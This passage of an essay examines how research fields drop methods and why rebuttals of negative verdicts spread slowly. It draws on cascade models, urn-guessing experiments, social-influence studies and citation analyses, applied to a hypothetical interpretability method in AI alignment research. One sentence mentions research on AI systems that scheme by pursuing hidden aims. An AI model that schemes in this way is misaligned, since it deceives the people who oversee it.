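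Under these assumptions, communities rarely reject true claims, and the greater danger is that they accept false ones. In one version of the model, tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time. Even with strict standards of proof, the community will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials as evidence that the real rate can be lower. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative.

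They also consider a more hopeful possibility, that negative results become easier to publish as more people believe a claim, because the results are more surprising. Under their formula, if researchers publish 10% of negative results when nobody believes the claim, they publish 28% when belief is at 20%, and 82% when it is at 80%. This greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted as facts. They mention a possible example, the hypothesis that animals prefer symmetrical mates. The first papers all supported it, and negative findings became more common later.

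A well-made negative result about a popular method is surprising enough to publish, so it will find an audience just when the field most needs it. A positive result about a discredited method should be publishable for the same reason, but hardly anyone still uses such a method, so people are less likely to happen to run an experiment that reveals its merits than one that reveals a popular method's faults.

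The model leaves out this difficulty because its tests continue until the community reaches a verdict, however unpromising the claim looks along the way. Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that real researchers lose interest, and that a field may require less certainty to discard a claim than to accept it. Their result shows that true claims tend to survive if people keep testing them, but leaves open whether people will do so.

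Even in the model, a single unlucky test can lead the community to discard a claim that starts with little support. Suppose the community is initially 30% confident that "M works", discards claims when confidence falls below 10%, and publishes every result. If tests miss a true claim 20% of the time and wrongly support a false one 5% of the time, one negative result lowers confidence to about 8%. A true claim would then have a one-in-five chance of being discarded after its first test.

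### The case for giving up quickly

A researcher might accept all of these calculations and still think that fields are right to drop methods after a few failures. The argument has three premises:

1. Most new methods are no better than existing ones, so most abandoned methods deserve it.
2. Researchers are few, and time spent on a hopeless method is time taken from something better.
3. A mistake isn't final, because somebody can always come back to the method later.

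Quick abandonment usually gives the right answer if most new methods fail, though the models don't show how many do. Suppose ten of every hundred new methods succeed in 60% of tests and the other ninety succeed in 40%. The researcher who stops testing a method when its failures first exceed its successes drops all ninety bad methods and, on average, 6.7 good ones, so about 93% of her rejections are correct. Zollman's simulations also support this, since every network eventually rejected a worse method and the well-connected ones did so sooner.

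A shortage of researchers may also justify giving up quickly. That depends on how much is lost if a researcher instead waits until failures exceed successes by a larger margin before she stops.

| Excess of failures at which she stops | Chance of losing the 60% method | Average trials spent on a 40% method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 3 | 30% | 15 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 |
| 10 | 2% | 50 |

Raising the margin from one to five would save about five more of the ten good methods, but it would add 1,800 trials of the ninety bad ones, or about 340 for each good method saved. Each of these trials produces 0.1 fewer successes on average than the established method would, and each later use of a saved method produces 0.1 more. The higher margin is therefore worthwhile only if people go on to use each saved method more than about 340 times. If only one new method in a hundred were good, they would have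 to use each one more than about 3,700 times. Denrell and March warned more generally that safeguards against rejecting good options also make people persist with poor ones.

One researcher may never use a method 340 times, but a field easily could. This is why Zollman, in a 2025 overview, calls exploration a kind of public good. The person who explores does the work and everyone shares the benefit, so people left to themselves may explore too little. Abandoning a method quickly can therefore make sense for each researcher and still be wasteful for the field. A small field is also more likely to lose a good method. Three groups working independently would all drop the 60% method about 30% of the time, compared with 2% for ten groups. The models support the claim that patience takes a lot of work, but they don't show that a small field should give up on methods quickly.

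The models offer the least support for the premise that revival stays possible. In Zollman's basic model, once everyone has dropped the new method, they never return to it. That result follows partly from the model's assumptions that nobody tries things at random, no newcomers arrive, and work on the old method provides no information about the new one. In a real field, a student who doesn't know the method's reputation may try it, or the arrival of a larger model may make it worth another look. If somebody retried the method every two years, and each attempt had the same one-in-three chance of lasting, the field would recover it after six years on average. Recovery could take longer, though, because a student who has heard that the method doesn't work may never try it, and each failed attempt adds to its bad reputation.

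Returning to an abandoned method can also become harder with time. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, analysed decision-makers whose information becomes more precise each time they accept an opportunity but falls back to a basic level each time they reject one. A laboratory that drops M may similarly lose the working code and the people who knew how to use it. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that early code and data that perform well can quickly become the standard and crowd out equally promising approaches that are harder to get working. Anyone who revived M would then have to compare a neglected method with a baseline that many people had spent years improving.

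Research on stomach ulcers shows that a field can return to a correct idea after neglecting it for decades. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and doctors now recognise them as the major cause of ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) examined the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation by the time he published. The delay is therefore poor evidence that one influential study can make a field neglect a correct idea, although the usual account blames Palmer's study for it.

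Not everyone in a field needs to be patient, though. In the worked example, one group that holds out until failures exceed successes by ten will abandon the better method only 2% of the time. Ten independent groups that each give up at the first excess failure protect the field equally well. Either way, testing a bad method takes an average of 50 trials in total. Most researchers could therefore leave M quickly without much risk to the field, provided that one group was willing to run all 50 trials on a method that everyone else had abandoned.

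## Experiments and surveys on following other people's judgments

In the cascade model, Carol drops M despite her own positive test because the two people before her dropped it. Economists have put almost 3,000 volunteers in similar positions, using coloured balls instead of research methods, and many don't copy the people before them. They give their own evidence more weight than they should under the model, so long runs of copying break more easily in the laboratory than in theory.

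### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the best-known version of the game. An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. The urns hold balls of two colours, and each colour makes up two-thirds of the balls in one urn. Each of six players privately sees one ball from the chosen urn. The players then guess in turn which urn it is, knowing all the earlier guesses, and earn money if they are right. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made them possible.

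Players might have agreed with one another without reasoning as the model assumes, even though this result looked like strong support for the theory. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this with their own experiment in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little sign that players were applying the rules of probability. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the players' choices much better.

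Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and worked out when a player would have earned more by following the others. In those situations, most players still kept to their own ball. The average player followed the others only when the odds that their own ball was misleading were above two to one, though a player who judged the odds correctly would have switched as soon as they passed even.

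In a comment with the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) showed that Weizsäcker's analysis overstated the mistake. It estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that occurred, although everyone in each game knew the true accuracy. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the same method to imaginary players with correct beliefs, those players looked biased too. They then used the true accuracies to analyse 30,683 decisions, nearly all of them from the same experiments. When players should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, rather than the 44% Weizsäcker had reported. When they should have trusted their own ball, they did so 92% of the time. Despite their mistakes, they still earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when following was right, and 93% when following was wrong.

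By this estimate, the average player switches when the chance that their own signal is wrong reaches about 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Carol's positive test had a 57% chance of being misleading, so the average player in her place would have kept M, and everyone after her would have learned something new. But in the example, Bob tossed a coin when his test cancelled Ann's, while real players in his position go with their own ball about 85% of the time. That makes his rejection more informative and raises Carol's figure to about 65%, between the two estimates, so it is a close call whether the average player would have kept M.

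For readers of the influential post, a positive test of their own had a 71% chance of being misleading, above both estimates. Stubbornness may therefore protect a field against copying one or two peers, but less so against a single source that everybody trusts.

### Do long cascades last?

Six players are too few to show whether a cascade would last. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the game with sequences of 20 and 40 students and varied how informative the balls were. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two guesses. The standard theory predicts that almost every sequence this long will enter a cascade and never leave it.

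| Accuracy of each ball | Players in a row | Sequences | First cascade never broke | Cascades per sequence | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 4% | 3.5 | 23% |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0% | 7.5 | 11% |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 13% | 3.0 | 31% |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 13% | 3.7 | 20% |

The first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of the 322 sequences. When players broke a cascade, the ball they had drawn contradicted it 84% of the time, so the break gave later players useful information.

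Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Applied to M, someone who thinks the method is good with probability π adopts it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how closely choices follow beliefs. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the perfect reasoners of the cascade model. Suppose λ is 5 for Carol, and leave Ann and Bob as they were. After a positive test, Carol puts M at 43% and still adopts it about 34% of the time. After a negative test she would put it at 12% and adopt it only about 2% of the time.

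So the next person can learn from her choice. If she adopts M, her test was very probably positive, and the chance that M is good rises from 25% to about 40%. If she rejects it, the chance falls to about 22%. In this model, a long enough line of people always ends up believing the truth.

Correction was slow in the experiment. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was wrong again about four times in five. The group moved towards the truth only because right cascades gave way to wrong ones even less often, in under 6% of cases. A field that goes through one or two cascades in a decade could therefore take a long time to correct a wrong verdict.

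Each ball in these games was also weak evidence. Goeree and colleagues ran one extra session with balls that were right 75% of the time, and the first cascade lasted through all 20 players in 28 of 30 sequences. This is only one session, but the result fits the table, where first cascades survived more often when the balls were more accurate. Copying may therefore last longest among people whose own tests are fairly good, although their cascades are also less likely to be wrong.

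Researchers differ from these players in ways that could make them copy more or less. A player gets the ball without effort and knows exactly how reliable it is. A researcher may need weeks to test M, and in theory even a little effort makes people copy sooner. But someone who has spent weeks on an experiment may trust it even more than players trust a ball. Perhaps the most important difference is that every player has to guess, while a researcher who doubts a verdict can work on something else, leaving no dissenting choice for others to see.

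### Professional traders

Most laboratory research on cascades has used students, and experts might behave differently. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, compared 54 students with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, who played in groups of five or six for 15 rounds. The traders made the theoretically correct choice 75% of the time and the students 81%. When that choice meant ignoring their own ball and joining a cascade, 49% of the traders and 61% of the students made it, though this difference could be due to chance. The two groups earned about the same.

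The traders avoided wrong cascades better than the students in a harder version of the game. Urn A held six balls of type a and one of type b, and urn B held five of type a and two of type b. A b-ball is fairly good evidence for urn B, but an a-ball is weak evidence for urn A, because both urns hold mostly a-balls. After two a-balls and one b-ball, the odds favour urn B by 50 to 36, even though simply counting the balls would suggest A. In this version, 8 of the traders' 66 cascade choices were wrong, compared with 25 of the students' 99.

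Unlike students, traders were also more willing to follow people who had chosen sensibly in earlier rounds. The rate at which traders joined wrong cascades fell from 13% in the first three rounds of a session to 2% in the last three.

If alignment researchers are like the traders, they will give more weight to a careful group's negative result than to a careless group's. But the traders saw the right answer after every round, so they could quickly learn whose choices were worth following. Researchers seldom get such feedback on a method they have dropped.

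Both groups did badly when counting gave the wrong answer, choosing correctly 44% of the time, compared with 81% in the rest of the harder version. Someone who counts the papers for and against M could make the same mistake, because one thorough test may outweigh several weak ones.

### Songs, lines and votes

Forum readers see many posts at once, often with the most popular at the top, and decide which to read, rather than taking turns as the players do. In the large experiment closest to this, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

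Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started at zero. This let them observe the same market develop eight times, whereas a research field develops only once.

When visitors could see the download counts, the gap between popular and unpopular songs widened, and a song's success varied from world to world. The songs that did best among people choosing independently rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. When a follow-up experiment listed the songs in a single column in order of downloads, instead of scattering them over a grid, success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

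Sorting could have this effect without changing anyone's opinion of a song, because people are more likely to try whatever is at the top. Similarly, a rebuttal on a forum might persuade everyone who reads it and still change little, because few people scroll down far enough to find it.

The music experiment may be too pessimistic, because it stopped before the worlds had finished changing. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed this and other experiments in which a worse option had an early lead, and found that the better option was gaining ground in each one. In a new experiment with longer sequences, the better option reached a stable majority in every trial.

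A worse option keeps its lead only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. In an example from van de Rijt, 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If later people's choices fall halfway between their own preferences and the earlier choices they see, 55% of the next group choose it. That lowers its overall share, so even fewer people choose it next, and its support eventually falls back to 15%.

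How long this takes depends heavily on how much weight people give to popularity. Suppose the first group has 20 people. If popularity and personal preference count equally, the better option takes the overall lead once about 105 people have chosen. If popularity gets three-quarters of the weight, it takes about 550 people, and if it gets nine-tenths, about 78,000. A music site might get that many visitors, but far fewer people work in technical AI safety.

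Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can easily find the less popular option, that it is just as useful when few others choose it, and that nobody punishes them for choosing it. A neglected research method may meet none of these conditions, because students don't hear about it, its code is out of date, and using it may put off reviewers.

One of the reanalysed experiments, by the psychologist Solomon Asch, suggests that a single dissenter can greatly reduce conformity. Asch asked people to match the length of a line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave that answer 37% of the time, and 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. However, the participants could see the lines for themselves. Researchers who haven't tested M have no similar evidence of their own, so a lone defender of M may influence them less.

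These experiments leave open whether disapproval spreads more easily than approval. In a 2013 experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website an artificial first vote, up or down. After a false up-vote, later readers were more likely to vote the comment up, and its score stayed too high. Readers largely corrected the false down-votes.

The down-votes did not snowball as the up-votes did, which counts against the idea that negative verdicts spread simply because people join in whenever they see something under attack. But readers also vote on posts reporting that M failed, and early up-votes could help such a post spread just as they would help a post in M's favour. A negative verdict might therefore spread widely because readers approved of the post that announced it, and a rebuttal with a few early up-votes could benefit in the same way.

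Readers can judge a comment in seconds, so correcting an unfair vote takes almost no effort. Overturning an unfair verdict on a method takes much more work. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect researchers to correct a mistaken rejection of M as readily.

### Harsh critics and promoted papers

Critics may also gain authority by being negative. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked people to read excerpts from favourable and unfavourable book reviews. Readers judged the unfavourable reviewers more intelligent and competent, but less likeable. If researchers react similarly, a dismissive post about M could make its author seem more expert than an equally careful defender. But Amabile measured what readers thought of the reviewers, and readers can think a critic intelligent without accepting the criticism. Researchers can also look at data and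 code, which are better grounds than tone for judging a critic.

Authors might gain influence by advertising their work. Chest surgeons tested this in a randomised trial with 112 papers from two surgical journals. One surgeon tweeted four papers a day for two weeks, and 11 colleagues retweeted them to a combined 52,893 followers. In 2020, they reported that the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations over a year, compared with 0.7 for the others.

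The publishing consultant Phil Davis rebuilt the list of papers from an appendix to an earlier article and could not find this effect. He reported in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that after about 2.4 years the tweeted papers averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9. That gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47). The list also contained 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the surgeons had said they excluded such articles. The surgeons had not shared their data when Davis published the reanalysis.

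The reanalysis doesn't prove that promotion has no effect, either. By a rough calculation, Davis's figures are compatible with anything from one citation fewer per tweeted paper to about 2.2 more (a 45% gain). Davis also pointed out that a single tweet with some retweets is a weak form of promotion. A post that most of a small field reads on the same day might have a much larger effect. Citation counts also don't show whether anybody changed their mind, since people cite papers they disagree with.

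### What researchers think their colleagues think

Votes, downloads and citations record what people do, but people sometimes hide what they believe. Hiding beliefs can lead to *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. Suppose that 50 researchers could be using M, and 30 of them privately think it deserves another try but assume that hardly anyone agrees. All 30 keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and their silence makes the assumption seem correct.

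An anonymous survey could detect this by asking researchers how likely they think M is to work and what they expect their colleagues to answer. A probability would be more useful than a yes or no. If people had copied one another, as in the cascade model, many of those with positive tests would still give answers near Carol's 43%. If they had all examined strong evidence against M, most would answer close to zero and correctly expect their colleagues to do the same. If they were only protecting their reputations, their private answers would be much more favourable than their public statements. The survey should also ask who had tested M personally, to show how many independent tests the answers were based on.

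First-hand reports describe pressures that might make researchers misjudge one another, though they can't supply these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computation. In Transformer's account of the field, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain more light-heartedly that academics joined in because "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

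These remarks concern a popular method, but the same pressures could work against an unpopular one. Students and funders who followed a few leaders into a line of research might also follow them out of it. Company rules can have a similar effect. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process influenced which projects people were willing to take on, because they didn't want to spend time on work they couldn't publish. An outsider might then assume a line of research had failed when its results had never been published.

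People cannot reliably tell why others disagree with them. Someone who thinks a research programme is misguided is likely to suspect that its members are following their leaders, while the members may say that they found the results promising. Collecting more opinions about motives cannot settle which explanation is right.

Outsiders can check patterns of contact, such as shared authorship, more easily than researchers' private beliefs. Transformer quotes a paper about research on scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden aims. Its authors warn of groupthink, partly because a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers that report such behaviour.

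David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers in that position can exchange results quickly, but they are less likely to hear from a stranger who got M to work.

### When following others is reasonable

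Alignment researchers have debated on their forum how far people in the field should rely on its leading thinkers. Some argue that researchers face too many questions to become experts on most of them, so everyone has to rely on other people's conclusions, and that most of the harm comes from hiding this. Others reply that researchers can at least investigate the few questions their careers will depend on, and that they should have deferred less on those.

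The second position is hard for a beginner to follow because judging even one difficult question may take years. It is more realistic for someone who has worked on interpretability for five years but still rejects M because of a post she once read.

People who defer can make their reasoning easier to check by separating why they hold a belief from the best argument for it. A student might say that she avoids M mainly because her mentor does, and add that M seems to need a larger model than she can afford. If someone refutes the point about cost, she may reasonably keep her opinion, but the listener knows to discuss M with her mentor.

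People also go along with a decision for the sake of teamwork. A research group may drop M because all its members need to use the same tools, even if half of them would have preferred to keep it. Outsiders who count each member's choice as a separate judgment against M will overestimate the evidence against it.

In the urn games, players who trusted their own ball too much lost a little money but gave useful information to everyone after them. Researchers can often provide the same benefit without that loss, because they can follow the majority and still publish what they found. The doctoral student who had M working tolerably well could take her mentor's advice to drop the method and still post her results, which might take her only an afternoon.

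## Citation records: how far rebuttals travel

The student's post can help only people who come across it, and someone who has heard that M doesn't work has little reason to look for it. Nobody records what researchers read, so scholars have used the reference lists in papers to check how often authors who cite a well-known claim also cite the replies to it. Mostly they don't, and the claim is usually cited about as often as before.

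### Seven fisheries papers

In 2011, the fisheries scientists Banobi, Branch and Hilborn examined seven papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, the seven papers had 2,982 citations between them, and their 24 rebuttals had 323. The average original received about 17 times as many citations a year as the average rebuttal.

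Banobi and colleagues also scored how citing authors treated the originals. Authors who didn't cite a rebuttal generally accepted the original without criticism. Those who did cite one were neutral on average, although every rebuttal argued that the original had misinterpreted its data. About 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal presented it as support for the original. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that only 5% of the citations of the originals were critical, and that the originals gained citations just as fast after the rebuttals came out as before.

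An author persuaded by a rebuttal might stop citing both the rebuttal and the original paper, as one reader of The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out. Citation records would then miss some of the rebuttals' success, but citations of the originals should have fallen, unless new citing authors replaced those who stopped. Branch and Hilborn were also not neutral judges of how authors should have treated one of the seven papers, because they had written four of its ten rebuttals.

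That paper, published by Boris Worm and colleagues in 2006, was mainly about marine biodiversity, but its press release highlighted a projection that all the species then fished at sea would collapse by 2048. *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* (Branch, 2013) checked what 664 later papers had cited it for and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. The rest cited it for other things, such as the benefits of biodiversity, and had no particular need to mention a dispute about the projection. Citation counts therefore exaggerate how many authors still believe a disputed claim.

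The projection lasted longest among people far from the dispute. It appeared in 18% of the citing papers from journals outside the relevant fields, such as business and religion. Authors working alone mentioned it 28% of the time, compared with 2% for teams of ten or more, where someone was more likely to know of the controversy. Worm's co-authors mentioned it in only 1 of the 55 later papers in which they cited their own work. If news of a rebuttal of M spread in the same way, the few people still working on M would hear of it first, while people in neighboring fields, who might have tried M or funded it, would hear late or not at all.

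### Larger studies in other fields

Seven papers are too few to support a general rule, but economists have found a similar pattern in their own field. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) collected all 56 comments challenging earlier papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2020. The comments averaged 7 citations a year, and the papers they challenged averaged 74. Even in three leading journals, only 41 of 205 references to a challenged paper came with a reference to the comment.

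Not knowing about the comments can't be the whole explanation. The journal asks the original authors to referee any comment on their work, so they almost certainly knew about it. Yet they cited the comment only 12% of the time when they later cited their own challenged papers. Some may have thought the criticism was wrong or unimportant. In a survey, the original authors were much less likely than the commenters to say that anyone citing the paper should also cite the comment.

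Other studies have examined whether criticism makes people cite the original less. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) compared 204 economics papers that somebody had tried to replicate, 111 of them without success, with others that had gained citations at a similar rate until then. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) used over 3,000 critical letters in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and several physics journals.

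A milder form of criticism is the negative citation, a sentence in a later paper that disagrees with an earlier one. For *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) had immunologists label 15,000 citations by hand, then trained software to classify all 762,355 citations in ten years of an immunology journal. About 2.4% were negative, and 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one.

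*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covered 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate.

| Study | Form of criticism | Papers criticised or retested | Later citations of those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
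| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | Comment in the same journal | 53 | Higher than before in 82% of cases |
| Coupé and Reed | Replication | 204 | No penalty for a negative result |
| Chen and colleagues | Critical letter | About 2,800 | No effect found |
| Catalini and colleagues | Negative citation | 7,741 matched with similar papers | Slightly lower after eight or more years |
| von Hippel | Replication | 98 | 5–9% lower after a failure, which could be chance |
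| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* | Failed replication | 228 | 14% lower on average, with the gap growing over time |

The rise in the first row is weak evidence by itself, because papers often gain citations faster as they become better known. Ankel-Peters and colleagues had enough data to compare citation trends before and after a comment for 40 papers. Growth slowed significantly for 23 of them, but citations clearly declined for only five. For the letters in the third row, Chen and colleagues read a sample from *PNAS* and found that only 65% were real criticism. Including the others would make any effect harder to detect.

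The psychology results are less contradictory than they look. Von Hippel had only a few years of citations after the replications, too few to easily show a decline that builds up slowly. The immunology papers also took eight years or more to show any penalty. A small, slow correction fits most of the table. But even a 14% decline leaves 86% of the citations, and a field may have changed methods several times in eight years.

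Several of the other psychology studies are less independent than they appear. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also found little change in citations after 95 replications, but these came from the same large project that von Hippel used. That project published about 100 replications together, so an author looking up one experiment could easily miss its replication. This may be one reason fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

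### Comparing a reply with an ordinary paper

Critics tend to choose famous targets, and almost any paper looks neglected beside a famous one. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) argues that a replication should instead be compared with what its authors or the journal would otherwise have published. It compares 428 replications in economics with three kinds of ordinary paper. The table shows the median replication's citations as a share of those received by both the average and the median paper in each comparison group, because a few highly cited papers can raise an average a great deal.

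| Compared with | Share of the average | Share of the median |
|---|---|---|
| The original study | 11% | 11% |
| Papers that cited the same original, from the replication's year | 52% | 95% |
| Other papers by the same authors that year | 78% | 100% |
| Other papers in the same journal issue | 49% | 75% |

A typical replication is therefore cited somewhat less than an ordinary paper, or about as often, and far more than the comparison with the original suggests. A few replications are cited so heavily that they reverse this result when the ratios are averaged. When Coupé and colleagues used the average instead of the median, replications came out ahead in all the fairer comparisons, in one case by 227%.

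This is good news for a student wondering whether a paper defending M would hurt her career. It is weaker evidence of how many people who know the negative result will hear of her reply, because a rebuttal can be cited as often as an ordinary paper and still miss most of the original's audience. To measure that reach, the rebuttal should be compared with the famous original, ideally by counting how many authors cite both. Coupé and colleagues accept the comparison for this purpose.

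### Building authority without new data

When authors cite only one side, later papers can add to a claim's authority without adding evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one medical claim through 242 papers and 675 citations. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-weakening disease, produce and are damaged by β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease.

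Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so loyalty to a famous laboratory doesn't explain the difference.

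Much of the claim's remaining spread came through review articles. An author who wanted a reference for the claim could cite a review, which cited an earlier review, which cited one of the four experiments. Greenberg counted all such chains and found that their number grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553, while supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the chains. The chain count exaggerates the growth, because a single new citation between two reviews can create thousands of chains. But a reader who saw dozens of papers repeating the claim could easily have believed that it rested on far more than four experiments.

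Some statements also became firmer as later papers repeated them. The idea that β amyloid appears before other damage began as a hypothesis, and later papers cited it as fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers with nothing about the timing. Authors didn't mention the six critical papers, although nobody had refuted them.

The same could happen to M if a survey article listed it as a failed method because of the March 2025 experiment and later papers cited the survey. Greenberg did no experiments and didn't try to settle whether the β amyloid claim was true. Similarly, tracing the citations would show how little evidence the verdict on M rested on, but not whether M works.

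### When the original result is negative

Nearly all these studies examine cases in which someone claimed an effect was real and someone else then cast doubt on it. The figures may not apply to the reverse case, in which a positive rebuttal challenges a negative verdict. Whether they do depends on why corrections spread so slowly.

The first published result should have an advantage whether it is positive or negative. By the time a reply appears, the original is in reading lists, talks and other papers' references. Catalini and colleagues describe the correction as having to start spreading from the beginning, since a reader would have to look through everything that cites the original to find it. A reply that says M works faces the same difficulty.

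Prominence should matter in both directions too. Economists whose papers were challenged had published an average of about six papers each in the top five journals, compared with 1.4 for the commenters. In the 15 disputes where the commenters were ahead on at least one measure of prominence, comments still received only 22% as many citations as the original, compared with 14% overall. A negative result from a famous laboratory would have the same advantage over a student's defence of M.

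People also forget evidence that doesn't fit what they already believe. The speaker in the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two, the speaker left out a fourth that disagreed, despite knowing it well and having collaborated with its authors. A researcher who is sure that M fails could just as easily forget a paper in which it succeeded.

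A positive rebuttal may be at a greater disadvantage because it is harder to word simply. "It didn't replicate" is short and easy to repeat, but a defender of M might have to say that it beats a linear classifier on larger models if somebody tunes it separately for each task. The disputed fisheries projection shows how well a simple claim can spread. Relative to text length, passages citing Worm's paper mentioned 2048 or its equivalents four times as often as the paper itself did. A short article isn't enough, though. The fisheries rebuttals in *Nature* and *Science* averaged 1.7 pages and did worse than those elsewhere, which averaged 7.2 pages and may have reached more of the right specialists.

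Other obstacles should be weaker when the correction is positive. Greenberg noticed that researchers hardly ever cited their own negative findings again, perhaps because they had nothing more to say about them. Someone who gets M to work can use it in later projects and cite the first success each time. She can also publish that success as an ordinary paper about a useful method. Robert Moffitt, a former editor of the *American Economic Review*, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises an old one than submit a comment.

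Fewer people may also have an interest in resisting a positive correction. Researchers who have built a project on a claim can lose a lot if it turns out to be false. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that relied on the β amyloid claim and found distorted citations in eight. Few projects depend on M being useless, although developers of rival methods may be glad if it is.

A negative verdict on a method drives away the people who would be most interested in a correction. Researchers who use the method have a reason to follow news about it, especially if it keeps failing them, but those who have dropped it are working on something else and may not open a paper with its name in the title. A positive rebuttal could therefore collect many citations from the method's few remaining users and change almost nobody else's mind.

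Citations are also a poor measure of how far a rebuttal travels. A researcher who avoids M because of a famous post will usually write a paper about another method and cite neither the post nor the rebuttal. Researchers often have to cite a positive claim they believe, but can leave the subject out if they believe a negative one. These studies give good reason to expect a rebuttal of a negative verdict to spread slowly, but no way to predict how slowly.

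Among the fisheries studies, the 2048 projection comes closest to a negative original with a more hopeful correction. The rebuttals had virtually no effect on how often people cited Worm's paper, much as in the other cases, though the authors closest to the dispute avoided the projection itself. But the projection was a forecast about fish, so nobody had to return to an abandoned method to find out that it was too gloomy.

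### Machine learning

Direct evidence from machine learning is limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the major conferences should have a special track for refutations and critiques. They acknowledge that little peer-reviewed evidence exists on what happens to critiques after publication, and they rely partly on anecdotes. One critique they mention has 2% as many citations as its target, but that again compares a reply with a famous paper.

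They do describe a dispute in which the original claim was the pessimistic one. In 2024, a paper in *Nature* and several conference papers warned of model collapse, in which AI models quickly get worse as developers train them on the output of earlier models. Later work found that this depended on training each new model only on output from the one before. When researchers mixed in real data, performance fell little or not at all. Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral, since several of them did the later work, and they don't measure how many people who heard the warning also heard the reply. Still, as in the dispute over M, the first result was correct under its own conditions, and people drew a much broader conclusion from it.

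Some corrections never become citable papers. One researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this only on Twitter, saying that the research community wouldn't value a publication about it. If the tuning was equally unfair in the comparison M lost, the person who noticed might make the same choice.

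Negative findings in machine learning can be wrong. In another example from Schaeffer and colleagues, researchers announced that a defence against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Anyone who had read only the first version would have underestimated the defence.

Citation counts would miss much of the discussion in alignment research because it takes place in forum posts, but an investigator could count links instead. If 40 later posts link to the negative result and 6 of those also link to the rebuttal, the overlap is 15%, which has the same meaning as in the economics study. Counting links would still miss everyone who dropped M without writing about it.

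### What a link could change

Banobi and colleagues wanted journals to link rebuttals prominently to the originals, and Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to do the same. Von Hippel would go further by requiring authors who cite a study to also cite its replications, and by having search engines rank replications higher. These measures would help readers who find the original first, as most people would when looking into a method they have heard about.

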